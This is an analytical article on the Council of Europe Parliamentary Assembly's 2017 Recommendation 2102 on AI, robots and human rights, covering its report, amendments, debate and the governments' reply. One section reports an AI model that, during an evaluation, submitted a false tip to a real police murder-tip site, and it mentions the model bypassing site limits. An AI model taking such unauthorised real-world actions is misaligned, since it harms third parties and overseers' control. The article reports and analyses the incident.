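# The Council of Europe Parliamentary Assembly's 2017 recommendation on artificial intelligence and human rights

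## The Council of Europe and the report behind the recommendation, 2015 to April 2017

*Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (Recommendation 2102) is a non-binding request from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe to European governments about artificial intelligence (AI), robots and personal data. The Assembly adopted it on 28 April 2017, based on a report by the French deputy Jean-Yves Le Déaut. The Assembly asked for guidelines on responsibility for what AI systems do, human control over machines, courts' use of AI and new privacy rights.

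### The institutions

Ten states founded the Council of Europe in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is separate from the European Union, and by 2017 its 47 members included every EU state as well as Russia, Turkey and Ukraine. It works largely through treaties, which bind the states that ratify them. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, under which people can take a government to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.

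The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) is made up of members of national parliaments. It can advise governments but cannot make law. The Committee of Ministers, which consists of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, makes the decisions. A recommendation needs two thirds of the votes cast in the Assembly. It then goes to the Committee, which replies but can reject everything in it. A recommendation therefore gives citizens no rights they can enforce in court, though it occasionally starts work that ends in a treaty.

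That had already happened with biomedicine. *Human rights in the robot age*, by the Dutch researchers van Est and Gerritsen (2017), traces the Oviedo Convention back to advice that the Assembly gave in 1991. The convention, the Council of Europe's 1997 treaty on human rights and biomedicine, ranks the interests and welfare of the human being above the sole interest of society or science. The other relevant treaty, Convention 108 of 1981, sets rules for the fair and lawful processing of personal data and lets people find out what others store about them and correct it.

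### From a motion to a report

On 24 June 2015, twenty-four members of the Assembly, eighteen of them French, tabled a three-paragraph motion with the same title as the later report and recommendation, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (Le Déaut, Abad and colleagues, 2015). They singled out responsibility for the acts of robots among the "fearsome legal and ethical questions" they foresaw. They expected driverless vehicles and "humanoid caregivers" in people's homes, and thought that transplants joining machines to bodies could make "cyborgs" real. They also wanted the Council of Europe to make proposals on the military use of these technologies. Because the Council had led on bioethics law, they argued, it should continue to act as a watchdog.

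In September 2015 the Assembly's Committee on Culture, Science, Education and Media took up the motion with Le Déaut as rapporteur, the member who writes a committee's report and presents it in the debate. He presided over the French parliament's office for scientific and technological assessment, in which deputies and senators study new technologies for both chambers. From 2014 he was also the Assembly's general rapporteur on scientific and technological assessment. In March 2017, six weeks before the Strasbourg debate, he tabled the French office's study of AI, *Pour une intelligence artificielle maîtrisée, utile et démystifiée* (de Ganay and Gillot, 2017).

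The committee turned to the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch institute that researches the effects of new technology on society, for the preparatory work. Van Est presented a paper to the committee in December 2016, and he and Gerritsen kept working on it until April 2017. In *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights*, Le Déaut (2017) thanks them for their help. His central chapters follow their paper closely, often sentence for sentence.

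Where the two texts differ, the researchers tend to be more careful. Le Déaut writes that almost half of people online use Facebook as their leading source of news. Van Est and Gerritsen put the figure at about 12% for all social media combined. They also cite researchers who in 2016 found no empirical evidence for strong alarm about "filter bubbles", the worry that personalised feeds cut people off from other views. Le Déaut raises the same worry but does not mention this finding.

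### The gap that Le Déaut saw

The "technological convergence" of the title is the merging of nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science, or "NBIC". Le Déaut sees biology becoming a technology, because physics and computing let scientists measure and alter living things, including human abilities. He also sees technology taking on properties of life, as engineers build systems that assemble or repair themselves, reproduce, or behave intelligently. His examples include engineered tissue, humanoid robots, software agents and programs that detect emotion.

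The legal argument compares these two movements. The human rights treaties on bioethics, especially Oviedo, deal with the first. They cover invasive techniques that work inside the body, and they protect patients through principles such as informed consent and respect for autonomy and private life. But much newer technology changes how people feel, think and deal with one another without entering the body. Le Déaut uses the Rathenau researchers' term "intimate technologies" for the whole range, including electrodes in the brain, devices that stimulate it from close by, social media that come between people, databases that hold information about them, and robots that imitate them. He reasons that if the electrode calls for protection because of what it does to a person's mind and freedom, the others may too, and some of Oviedo's principles could extend to them.

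A surgeon who implants an electrode acts on one patient, and a doctor can examine the effects, whereas a company that adjusts what appears on a screen acts on millions of people, mostly a little at a time, and they can look away. The case for treating the two alike gets stronger the more the company's influence can be shown to work and the less people notice it.

Le Déaut discusses six example technologies: self-driving cars, care robots, e-coaches, AI for "social sorting" (putting people into groups in order to treat them differently), AI in the courts, and augmented reality, which lays virtual objects over the physical world. He explicitly excludes robots and drones in defence, although the motion had asked for proposals on military use; the subject returned only when the Assembly amended the draft. He spends two paragraphs, mostly about car crashes, on responsibility for robots, which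 was the first concern raised in the motion. He lists the parties who might be to blame, from the manufacturer to the road authority, and calls for clearer rules but doesn't propose any.

### E-coaches and hidden persuasion

An e-coach is software, often in a wristband such as the Fitbit, that records how its owner sleeps, eats or moves and advises on how to do better. Le Déaut calls this voluntary self-surveillance. He does not object to users' motives, but he is troubled by how many other parties have a stake in the device. People who use an e-coach to take control of their lives may end up giving that control to others. An employer could press staff to wear one and then steer them towards a certain way of life. The developers hold the data and also write the advice. Third parties receive data for their own commercial purposes, sometimes even when the owner is not using the app. Van Est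 and Gerritsen give the example of Runkeeper, a fitness app with 33 million registered users. The Norwegian Consumer Council complained about the app to the national data protection authority.

Le Déaut proposes modest remedies. He wants developers to disclose their methods of persuasion and how they earn money, and he suggests a seal of approval to inform buyers about quality.

Unlike an e-coach, which presents itself as a coach, most online persuasion is not openly presented as persuasion. Le Déaut cites an experiment in which, he writes, Facebook and academics at Cornell University tried in 2014 to influence the emotions of almost 700,000 users through their news feeds, without the users' consent or proper approval from an ethics committee. The experiment actually took place in 2012, the date given in the Rathenau text, and was published in 2014.

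*Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports an experiment on 689,003 people who used Facebook in English. From 11 to 18 January 2012, the researchers withheld some positive posts by friends from one group's feeds and some negative posts by friends from another's. Each group had a control group that lost a similar share of posts at random. Software marked a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. Any given emotional post had a 10% to 90% chance of being left out at a given viewing, depending on the user, but it stayed visible on the friend's own page. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users themselves wrote, across more than three million posts.

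When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. When they saw fewer negative posts, the share of negative words fell by 0.07 points and the share of positive words rose by 0.06. Measured by Cohen's d, which expresses a difference as a fraction of the ordinary spread between individuals, these effects ranged from 0.001 to 0.02. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect. People who saw fewer positive posts also wrote about 3% fewer words, a clearer effect.

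Kramer and colleagues respond to the objection that the effects were small by calculating that, at Facebook's size, even the smallest would have amounted to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. That is a fair point about the total, but it does little to support Le Déaut's description of users as "practically defenceless" against feeds that were "predominantly negative or positive". Before the experiment, about 47 posts in 100 contained a positive word and 22 a negative one, so the feeds already leaned positive, and users at the low end of the range lost only about five of those 47. The researchers also measured words and inferred moods from them.

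Le Déaut's argument is stronger on consent. The researchers took agreement to Facebook's general data policy as informed consent. Verma, the editor-in-chief of the journal that published the study, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that it was a matter of concern that Facebook's practices may not have been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. As a private company, Facebook had no obligation to follow the American rules for research on human subjects. The experiment therefore had no ethics approval, and no rule had required it. This is good evidence for the part of Le Déaut's argument that matters most for law, his objection that people have less protection when a company experiments on them than when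 a psychologist does. The experiment is still poor evidence of great power over anyone's feelings.

### Care robots

Le Déaut discusses care robots at greater length than most of his other examples and has mixed views on them. The Japanese robot Robear can lift a patient out of bed without a human carer. Machines that help old people wash and dress may give them back some independence. The Dutch robot Alice asks the people in its care whether they have called their families lately. Several studies of Paro, a soft robot seal for nursing homes, "seem to suggest", he writes, better mood, less depression and more conversation among residents.

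The same machines can restrict an old person's freedom if their makers program them that way. This raises the questions of how hard a robot may insist that someone take a pill and what should happen if the person refuses. Le Déaut sees a danger of paternalism, in which a developer who has never met the patient decides what is good for her. Another danger is that people readily attribute feelings and intentions to machines, a tendency that designers of social robots use. A confused patient may mistake the robot for a grandchild and lose interest in the real one. Le Déaut also fears what the psychologist Sherry Turkle calls deskilling, a growing inability to cope with other people and their shortcomings.

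The most practical safeguard he mentions comes from Value Ageing, an EU research project. Its participants recommended that a robot announce what it is about to do and that the user be able to cancel the action or switch the robot off. This is about the closest thing in the report to an argument for the most sweeping line in its draft recommendation, that every machine must remain under human control.

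### AI in the courts

The passage on courts is short and surprisingly friendly to the technology. Software promises more consistent decisions and much shorter proceedings, and a litigant who can estimate the chances of winning may never sue. Le Déaut assumes that computers could take sound decisions in uncomplicated cases without breaching Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a fair trial. He attaches conditions for judges who use such a tool:

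- the parties should know that an AI tool is assisting the judge, and how it affects the decision;
- the judge remains responsible for the final decision, even one reached with the system's help;
- a judge who departs from the system's advice has to record it.

The last condition may work against the one before it, because a judge who must record every disagreement but need not record agreement has a slight, constant incentive to agree. Le Déaut took the rule from the Rathenau text, where its purpose is transparency, and neither text discusses this side effect.

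His main objection is bias. Reporters in the United States had found that software for setting bail was biased against African Americans, though he adds that its real impact "might not be that clear". Article 6 requires "equality of arms", a fair balance between prosecution and defence. When the police use AI to find suspects, he argues, there can be no such balance unless the prosecutor, defence lawyer and judge can all check how the system reached its conclusion. He therefore wants the system to log what it did and for what purpose. He also wants minimum standards common to all member states, since separate national rules would give people different degrees of protection under the same Article 6.

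### The right to refuse to be measured, analysed or coached

Le Déaut argues that existing law leaves two needs unmet, and he proposes a new right for each. The first would let people refuse profiling, location tracking and the influence of an e-coach.

His first reason is that much of the equipment works at a distance, so most people do not know they are being measured and cannot object. Those who do know have few ways to avoid it. When Dutch consumers complained that shops were tracking them by their phones' Wi-Fi signals, two members of the government told them to switch the phones off. Data protection law helps only in part, because it usually does not cover people whom the data do not identify, and people rarely find out that software has withheld an advertisement from them or raised a price because it classed them as rich. His political reason may be the strongest. People debate each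 new device or scandal separately, with security or business interests usually winning, and privacy is lost gradually because no one debates the combined effect.

Le Déaut shows how much others can learn by stating that an analysis of what people like on social networks can "pinpoint" their private traits more accurately than humans can. He puts the accuracy at 85% for politics, 83% for sexuality, 82% for religion and 95% for ethnic origin, but gives no source. Three of the four figures match those in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013), which the Rathenau researchers cite.

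| | Le Déaut | Kosinski and colleagues | Groups the model had to tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 85% | 85% | Democrats and Republicans |
| Sexuality | 83% | 88% for men, 75% for women | gay and straight users |
| Religion | 82% | 82% | Christians and Muslims |
| Ethnic origin | 95% | 95% | African Americans and Caucasian Americans |

Kosinski and colleagues recorded which pages 58,466 American volunteers had marked with a Facebook "Like" and trained a statistical model to predict personal traits from those Likes. They did not compare the model with human judges. The 83% figure does not appear in their study, and it is not the average of the two figures for men and women.

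Their percentages give the probability that the model, given two random users from different groups, say one Christian and one Muslim, correctly tells which is which. Statisticians call this measure the area under the curve, or AUC, and random guessing would score 50%. It is easily mistaken for the share of people the model would label correctly. Because 90% of the users in the religion sample were Christian, a program that labeled everyone Christian would be right 90% of the time without being able to tell the two groups apart.

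The difference is large for rare traits. In the study's data, 4.3% of men counted as gay. Suppose a model correctly identifies 80% of them and wrongly flags 20% of the other men, which is roughly what a score of 88% could mean. Then about 85 of every 100 men it flags would be straight, so "pinpoint" is the wrong word.

Kosinski and colleagues warn, though, that such predictions could threaten a person's freedom or even life whether or not they are correct. They found that fewer than 5% of the users they had labelled as gay had "liked" an openly gay group. The model worked from innocuous tastes in music and television. Someone who carefully keeps quiet about a trait may still reveal it, which is a better argument for a right to refuse analysis than the percentages are.

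### The right to human contact

The second right, to "meaningful human contact", adapts a phrase from a 2015 call by hundreds of scientists and other experts to ban offensive weapons that operate beyond "meaningful human control". Van Est and Gerritsen applied the idea to areas where human company matters, such as raising children and caring for the old. Le Déaut adopts the right, arguing that it would protect a person's well-being and prevent the loss of social and emotional skills. In his view, robots should do routine jobs, and people should keep the tasks that call for emotional, intimate and personal involvement.

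The Dutch text gives more of the reasoning. Van Est and Gerritsen draw on research into solitary confinement, which deprives prisoners of sympathetic company and touch, and on researchers who doubt that a care robot can make up for missing human contact. They also claim that caring for others is a human responsibility that nobody should hand to a machine. The comparison with prison is strained, because a robot in a nursing home need not displace human company, and the Paro studies suggest, if anything, that residents talk to each other more. The right would guard against care homes buying robots in order to employ fewer people. Le Déaut does not estimate the cost of human care, although residents can choose a human carer only where someone pays for one.

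The draft recommendation left out parts of both proposals. The Rathenau researchers wanted the Council of Europe to decide in which contexts, including care, people have a right to human contact. The draft limits this right to older people and people with disabilities, who should have the opportunity to choose a human over a robot.

The larger change was to the kind of instrument proposed. With the precedent of 1991 in mind, van Est and Gerritsen's main recommendation was that the Assembly call for a new convention, a treaty to safeguard human rights "in the robot age". Le Déaut praised their work and adopted most of their analysis, but his draft asks the Committee of Ministers for guidelines instead of a convention. Le Déaut records that the culture committee adopted the draft unanimously on 22 March 2017.

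## What the Assembly adopted on 28 April 2017

The Assembly followed Le Déaut in preferring guidelines to a convention. It did not ask for a treaty on AI in Recommendation 2102, and the only treaty work it requested was the completion of an update to Convention 108 that was already under way. The recommendation has five introductory paragraphs, followed by six in which the Assembly took a position or asked someone to act.

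### Paragraphs 6 to 11

In paragraph 6, the Assembly thought the world needed internet governance that does not depend on "private interest groups or just a handful of States", but it did not name anyone to set it up.

Paragraph 7 makes two direct calls on the Committee of Ministers. One (7.1), the closest the Assembly came to binding law, was to finish modernising Convention 108 "without further delay". Boriss Cilevičs (2017), a Latvian Socialist, pointed out in an opinion for the Committee on Legal Affairs and Human Rights that work on the update dated from a 2010 decision. The drafting committee had finished in June 2016, but the governments had still not adopted the result. Under the draft that Le Déaut described, people could ask for the reasoning behind data processing when its results affected them. They could also object to a significant decision that a machine had made without anyone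 considering their views.

The Assembly's other call (7.2) was for a framework on care robots and assistive technologies within the Council of Europe's Disability Strategy for 2017 to 2023. Le Déaut had written mostly about robots that care for old people, but a disability strategy does not cover old people without disabilities.

In paragraph 8 the Assembly urged the Committee of Ministers, without setting a deadline, to have the relevant Council of Europe bodies study how intelligent devices and technological convergence affect human rights. The study was to cover fields including genetics, neuroscience and big data.

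The proposals specific to AI are in paragraph 9. The Assembly proposed guidelines, without saying who should write them, on four subjects:

- transparency, public regulation and operators' accountability (9.1), which takes in human responsibility for what AI systems do, the handling of personal data, what the public should know about the value of its data and about profiling, and the design of persuasion software;
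- common standards for courts that use AI (9.2);
- human control over every machine, robot and AI artefact (9.3);
- new privacy rights (9.4), namely to refuse profiling, location tracking and the influence of a "coach", and, for older people and people with disabilities, to choose contact with a human being over a robot.

The Assembly adopted only one line on courts. It left out Le Déaut's conditions, such as the judge's responsibility for the final decision, so the drafters of any guidelines would have to look for them in his report. Cilevičs, unlike Le Déaut, offered a legal basis for protecting human contact. He wrote that Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which prohibits torture and inhuman or degrading treatment, might apply if robots replaced human company completely. In an extreme case, a neglected resident might therefore have a claim even if no new right were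 created.

In paragraph 10, which concerns automated targeting, the Assembly appealed to states, including observer states and those whose parliaments are observers at the Assembly. In paragraph 11, it called for co-operation with the European Union and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, to ensure "a consistent legal framework and effective supervisory mechanisms at international level". This does not necessarily mean a treaty, because the Assembly named no new instrument and existing laws that fit together would also make a consistent framework.

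### What the Legal Affairs Committee changed

Cilevičs's committee approved his opinion three days before the debate and proposed four amendments to Le Déaut's draft.

| Subject | Draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Oviedo Convention | Mentioned only for its anniversary conference | Also quoted for its rule that the human being comes before the sole interest of society or science (paragraph 4) |
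| Convention 108 | "finalise" the update | "finalise without further delay" (7.1) |
| Responsibility for AI | "operators' accountability" in general terms | Responsibility lies with the human being in all circumstances (9.1.1) |
| Weapons | Nothing | Appeal to states on automated targeting (paragraph 10) |

With the last two amendments, the legal committee restored concerns from the 2015 motion that had dropped out along the way.

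Cilevičs based the paragraph on weapons on Resolution 2051 of 2015, on drones and targeted killings. That resolution called on states to refrain from using automated procedures to target individuals based on communication patterns or other data from mass surveillance. The 2017 recommendation "reiterates" this call and extends it to all combat equipment with AI, and to any other equipment or software that might damage people, property or data, or interfere with privacy, free expression or equality.

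The appeal is too narrow in that it concerns people whom a machine selects from surveillance data, which leaves out a weapon that picks its targets from its own camera images. It is also too broad, because the Assembly extended a ban on selecting people for killing or injury to software that might merely interfere with privacy, and it is hard to tell what a government would have to stop doing to comply.

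### Who answers for what a machine does

Cilevičs thought AI was special because it gathers and processes new data and can produce results that its programmers did not directly envisage, whereas ordinary software does what its programmer's instructions provide for. Lawyers might then ask whether an AI system can hold rights of its own, a question he left to science fiction. They might also ask who is responsible when it does damage or violates human rights. He thought this second question had "already become topical in real life", and he answered that a human being is always responsible.

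He gave little argument for it, and admitted that hardly anyone had the expertise to advise on the subject. But a good argument for it is that if unpredictability were an excuse, a company would be responsible for less harm the less it understood its own product, and the people it harmed would have no one to hold responsible.

Cilevičs contrasted his view with that of the European Parliament, the EU's elected assembly, which is separate from PACE. Its resolution of 16 February, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), asked the European Commission to examine several ways of paying for damage done by robots. These included compulsory insurance, a compensation fund, limited liability for makers and owners who pay into such a fund, and, "in the long run", a legal status that would make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The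 members of the European Parliament (MEPs) reasoned that when a robot takes its own decisions, the traditional rules may not identify anyone who has to pay. The idea has a precedent in companies, which are legal persons and can owe money.

The two assemblies' positions were closer than Cilevičs made them seem. The MEPs asked the Commission only to consider the new status. They also wrote that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage" and that people must control intelligent machines at all times. They were writing about compensation, whereas he was writing about human rights violations. The assemblies disagreed about the future. The MEPs left open whether a human must always be responsible, while PACE held that one must be, "no matter what the circumstances may be".

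An electronic person with a well-filled fund might pay a victim faster than a lawsuit would. But nobody can dismiss or imprison it, and its makers might come to treat the fund as the limit of what they owe. Cilevičs's rule guards against that but does not provide money for the victim. The MEPs had done more work on compensation.

The first sentence of his rule, paragraph 9.1.1, places responsibility for any act with "the human being". Under the second, which covers only human rights violations, a system's "independent decision making" cannot exempt its "creators, owners and managers" from accountability, even if no "responsible human commander or operator" ordered the harmful act. A victim would still have to show that a violation had occurred and connect it to somebody.

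The Assembly did not define any of the three roles. The creators of a care robot might include the firm that built its body, the firm that wrote its software and a third firm whose AI model the software uses. A nursing home may own the robot but only rent the software. The robot's manager could be the home's director or the nurse on the night shift. Le Déaut thought that the seller and the road authority, among others, might be to blame for a car crash, but neither fits well into any of the three roles.

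The Assembly also did not say how to divide responsibility among those it named. In the debate, the French member Reiss asked whether the maker of a surgical robot or the hospital that bought it would be liable for an accident. Reiss also asked whether the education system or the machine that processed the data would be responsible if a student got the wrong university place. Under 9.1.1 the machine is never responsible, so the education system would be responsible for the university place. In the surgical case, either the maker or the hospital could still be liable. The MEPs, by contrast, had suggested a rule of thumb, that the longer a robot's training and the greater its capacity to learn, the more responsibility its trainer should bear.

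### The false tip in Philadelphia

An AI model later did the kind of thing Cilevičs had in mind. Anthropic, an American AI company, had told its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July 2026 the model filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records. It had been marked as spam and had never reached an investigator.

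Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of misbehaviour, including submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and rates the real-world impact of the cases found so far as minimal. The company also said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

Paragraph 9.1.1 deals well with the first defence a company might try. The model chose to send the police a false tip without anyone at Anthropic telling it to, but under the Assembly's rule that is no excuse. Blame is also easy to assign here, because Anthropic created the model, owned it and ran the test. If a marketing firm had rented the model through a cloud provider and run it on the same pages, three companies would have been involved, and each could have blamed the other two.

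The rule is less helpful after that. Its second sentence applies only to human rights violations, and a tip that ended up as spam does not seem to have violated anyone's rights. If the tip had named an innocent man and the police had arrested him, he might have had a complaint against the police. To hold Anthropic accountable, he would have had to argue that the violation was "committed with the use of" its system, although the police had not used that system or known that it was involved.

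The first sentence covers the act itself but sets no consequence for it. It does not require a company to look for such acts, tell the people affected within a set time, or compensate them, and the police found this tip only because Anthropic came forward. It is also unclear which "human being" is meant. It could be the engineer who designed the test or whoever allowed it to run on live websites, but Anthropic itself is not a human being. The United States is only an observer at the Council of Europe, and an Assembly recommendation would not bind a company even in a member state.

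### Power that people can take back

Le Déaut wrote the line on human control (9.3), and the Assembly adopted it unchanged. Its first half states that every machine must remain under human control, which could mean that a person approves each action, watches and can step in, or only set the limits beforehand. In his report, Le Déaut considered "meaningful human control" relevant to the judiciary too. The recommendation omits the word "meaningful", which would have ruled out purely nominal control, such as a judge signing whatever the software proposes.

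The second half, "any power it is given must be able to be withdrawn from it", is more concrete. Power here can reasonably mean any task, permission or access that people have given a machine. The Assembly did not say who may order a withdrawal, or when they must. Anthropic made such a withdrawal after the Philadelphia incident, when it cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

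That removed the power the model had misused, but it could not unsend the tip, and someone had to notice the problem first. Other safeguards work earlier, on single actions, like the cancel option that the Value Ageing researchers wanted for care robots. The charter that the MEPs attached to their resolution treats reversibility as a condition of control. Under it, a robot's programming should identify which of its actions can be undone and how, so that users can undo mistakes. By that standard, a model should be most careful with forms that go to the police.

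Withdrawal can also be possible but unaffordable. A hospital can take medication planning away from a program at any time, as long as it still employs someone who could do the job instead. If 9.3 is to mean much, somebody has to keep those people on the payroll, which costs much more than an off switch.

The power must also be revocable "insofar as the machine in question is intelligent solely through its software", a puzzling condition that Le Déaut did not explain. He may have meant it as a reason for revocability, on the view that a machine that owes its intelligence to a program has no claim to keep any power. Or he may have meant to limit the rule to such machines, since his report is about machines merging with living things, and nobody should be able to revoke the abilities of a person with a brain implant. The difference hardly matters for a model like Claude, which is software and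 so is covered by either reading.

### The debate and the vote

Ten members spoke after the two rapporteurs, and none of them opposed the text. The verbatim record, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe's *Eighteenth sitting* (2017), shows that they disagreed about how much law to make. Comte, a Swiss member speaking for the Liberals, said that Convention 108 came from "the dinosaur era" of technology and needed updating, but warned that members of parliament love to legislate and sometimes overdo it. He wanted minimal framework laws limited to principles, because technology would quickly make any detailed rule obsolete. Schennach, an Austrian speaking for the Socialists, was just as worried about the speed of change but wanted more law, both national legislation and "many conventions".

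Le Déaut agreed with Comte about over-legislating but said that lawmakers must not abdicate their responsibility. As a compromise, his report had suggested "biodegradable rules" that lawmakers would review regularly, but he had not included them in his draft. Paragraph 9.1.1 is some evidence for Comte's view, because a principle written in 2017 applies easily to a model released years later. The drawback, as the Philadelphia case shows, is that a court would find very little in the paragraph to apply.

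Schneider, a French member, wanted the Assembly to set up a committee of scientists, elected representatives, trade unionists and philosophers to work with the European Parliament and the United Nations. He objected that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon had created their own foundation for responsible AI and were acting as "both judge and jury". The idea did not become an amendment, and the adopted text does not provide for such a committee.

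Several speakers regretted that the report did not cover employment. Schennach cited studies in which up to 49% of jobs would disappear, and asked how states would pay for health care and social security if robots did the work and too few people paid taxes. Le Déaut had said at the outset that employment was beyond the scope of his report, and nobody proposed an amendment on it. In February, the MEPs had asked the Commission to monitor job losses and to study whether social security systems would remain viable.

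The culture committee had unanimously approved the four amendments. Its chair, Ariev of Ukraine, proposed that the Assembly treat them as agreed, and no one objected. So the rule on human responsibility passed without a separate vote, and no speaker had examined its wording. The Assembly then adopted the whole text by 43 votes to none, with no abstentions.

The Assembly had 324 seats at the time, so fewer than one vote was cast for every seven seats. The low turnout made no legal difference because the two-thirds majority counts only votes cast. It was a Friday, the last day of the session week, and Le Déaut regretted that the timing marked the subject as minor. Ariev called it a pity that more members could not take part, and Rouquet, the vice-president in the chair, ended the item by regretting the absences. Because the chamber was nearly empty, the unanimous vote is weak evidence of how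 much support the proposals had. The Assembly's own news item, *Intelligent artefacts should not challenge different dimensions of human rights*, mentions human control, courts and the new privacy rights, but not the rule on human responsibility or the appeal on weapons.

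## The governments' reply of October 2017 and what came of it

Less than two weeks after the vote, at a meeting on 10 and 11 May 2017, the Committee of Ministers' deputies decided to send the recommendation to the Council of Europe's expert committees for comment. The media committee received the request in an email, *Request for CDMSI comments on PACE Recommendation 2102(2017)*, which IRPCoalition (2017), an internet rights network, passed on to its mailing list. The committee's members had until 29 May to comment, and the secretariat planned to have a draft ready two days later. On 17 October the deputies adopted the Committee of Ministers' eleven-paragraph reply, which the Assembly issued as Doc. 14432.

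### The expert committees

The data protection committee, which oversees Convention 108, was the most enthusiastic. Its bureau "fully" supported the call for transparency and accountability and wanted the recommendation to lead to more detailed work. It also regretted that the update of Convention 108 was still unfinished after six years, a complaint about the governments, since the drafters had long finished their part. The bureau believed the update already contained several answers to the Assembly's concerns, and it proposed to focus more on AI in 2018 and 2019. The ministers attached these comments to their reply.

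The media committee mostly pointed to existing work. In the Council of Europe's *CDMSI comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102 (2017)* (2017), it answered the call for accountability by citing three earlier recommendations to governments, on human rights and business, internet freedom, and the rights of internet users. It was also preparing a recommendation on internet intermediaries and a report on algorithms and human rights. It left data protection to the data protection committee.

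Russia's delegation to the media committee refused to take part. It said in a footnote that it "regretfully" could not comment because the Assembly had suspended Russia's membership and Russian members of parliament could not join in its activities. The Assembly had actually suspended the Russian members' voting rights, after the annexation of Crimea in 2014. The refusal was therefore about that dispute and unrelated to AI.

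In the Council of Europe's four-paragraph *CDDH comments on the Parliamentary Assembly Recommendation 2102(2017)* (2017), the Steering Committee for Human Rights treated the subject as important "particularly as regards bioethics" and endorsed the bioethics committee's comments, which were in a restricted document. The Steering Committee offered to help with Convention 108 and care robots if the ministers decided to pursue them, and said it could bear the Assembly's concerns in mind when it looked at older people's rights in 2018.

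The data protection, media and human rights committees did not address human control, automated targeting or the use of AI in courts. Data protection and media specialists could reasonably consider these topics outside their remit, but it is harder to see why a human rights committee did not comment on fair trials.

### The reply, request by request

The ministers agreed with the "general thrust" of the recommendation. They took many of their answers from the experts' comments, sometimes almost word for word.

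| Request | The ministers' answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| World internet governance (6) | None | No specific answer |
| Finish updating Convention 108 (7.1) | They knew it was urgent; negotiations were continuing | Accepted, already under way |
| Framework for care robots (7.2) | Further work on disability "could aim at" guidance on access to them | Left open |
| Study the effects on human rights (8) | Guidelines on big data; a planned bioethics action plan | Existing and planned work |
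| Transparency and accountability (9.1) | The Convention 108 update, two older recommendations, and data protection work on AI in 2018–2019 | Mostly existing work |
| Standards for AI in courts (9.2) | None | No specific answer |
| Human control over machines (9.3) | None | No specific answer |
| New privacy rights (9.4) | Noted; other activities would deal with some of the proposals, and the human rights committee should consider older people | Existing work |
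| No automated targeting (10) | None | No specific answer |
| International co-operation (11) | Agreed | Accepted in general terms |

The ministers' silence on targeting is the easiest to excuse, because the Assembly had addressed that appeal to states and not to the Committee of Ministers. But courts and human control were among the Assembly's four subjects for guidelines. The ministers wrote that they had noted proposals "in a wide variety of areas", then gave examples that closely match the human rights committee's list, which had also left out courts and human control. They never argued against either idea. Both were probably left out because no expert committee had supplied a sentence about them.

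The ministers also did not mention the media committee's report on algorithms, which would have helped their case because it was the work in progress closest to what the Assembly had asked for.

The ministers' answer to paragraph 8, which requested a study, was weak in another way. They cited the data protection committee's guidelines on big data as a "concrete illustration" of a response, but the committee had adopted those guidelines on 23 January 2017, three months before the Assembly voted. CR International's *Guidelines on Protecting Individuals' Personal Data in a World of Big Data* (2017) also records that Germany and Ireland objected to them and that three other states abstained.

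### Accountability as data protection

The ministers treated the whole of paragraph 9.1 as a call for transparency and accountability from operators, and answered mainly by citing the new duties in the update to Convention 108. They neither accepted nor rejected the Assembly's rule that a human being is always responsible.

Those duties are more precise than anything in the Assembly's text. The Council of Europe's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2018) places the main duties on the "controller", meaning any person, company or public body with decision-making power over the processing of data. The controller must examine the likely effect on people's rights before processing begins, and must design the processing to prevent or minimise the risk of interfering with those rights. It must also be able to prove to a supervisory authority that it complies. States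 must provide sanctions and remedies for violations, whereas the Assembly had set no consequences.

But all of this depends on personal data. If a nursing home buys a lifting robot with a camera and decides what the camera records, the home is the controller. If the robot drops a resident because of a software fault, she can ask to see the recording and to know the reasoning behind any processing whose results were applied to her. But the convention does not settle whether the home or the manufacturer should pay for her broken hip. A manufacturer that never handles the data is neither a controller nor a "processor" (someone who handles data on a controller's behalf), even though, as the robot's creator, it is the first party the Assembly wanted to hold accountable.

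The rule on automated decisions has a similar gap. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them if it rests "solely" on automated processing and nobody has considered their views. If a judge signs whatever the software proposes, the decision may not count as solely automated, and the rule may not apply. States may also lift this protection by a law that contains other suitable safeguards.

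The right to learn the reasoning behind data processing is more useful, because it applies even when a decision isn't based solely on automated processing. Le Déaut argued that prosecution and defence must both be able to check a system, and this right would give a defendant some of that ability. However, states may restrict it to protect criminal investigations, national security or the independence of the judiciary, as long as the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. A defendant could therefore lose the right in the kind of case Le Déaut had in mind.

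### Convention 108+

The Assembly got the update it had asked for about a year later. The ministers had asked the Assembly for an opinion on the draft protocol on 5 July 2017, while they were still negotiating, and its Standing Committee gave one on 24 November. According to the Council of Europe's *Decision of the Committee of Ministers* (2018), the ministers adopted the protocol at Elsinore on 18 May 2018 and stressed the importance of joining it quickly. It opened for signature on 10 October 2018. The amended convention is known as Convention 108+.

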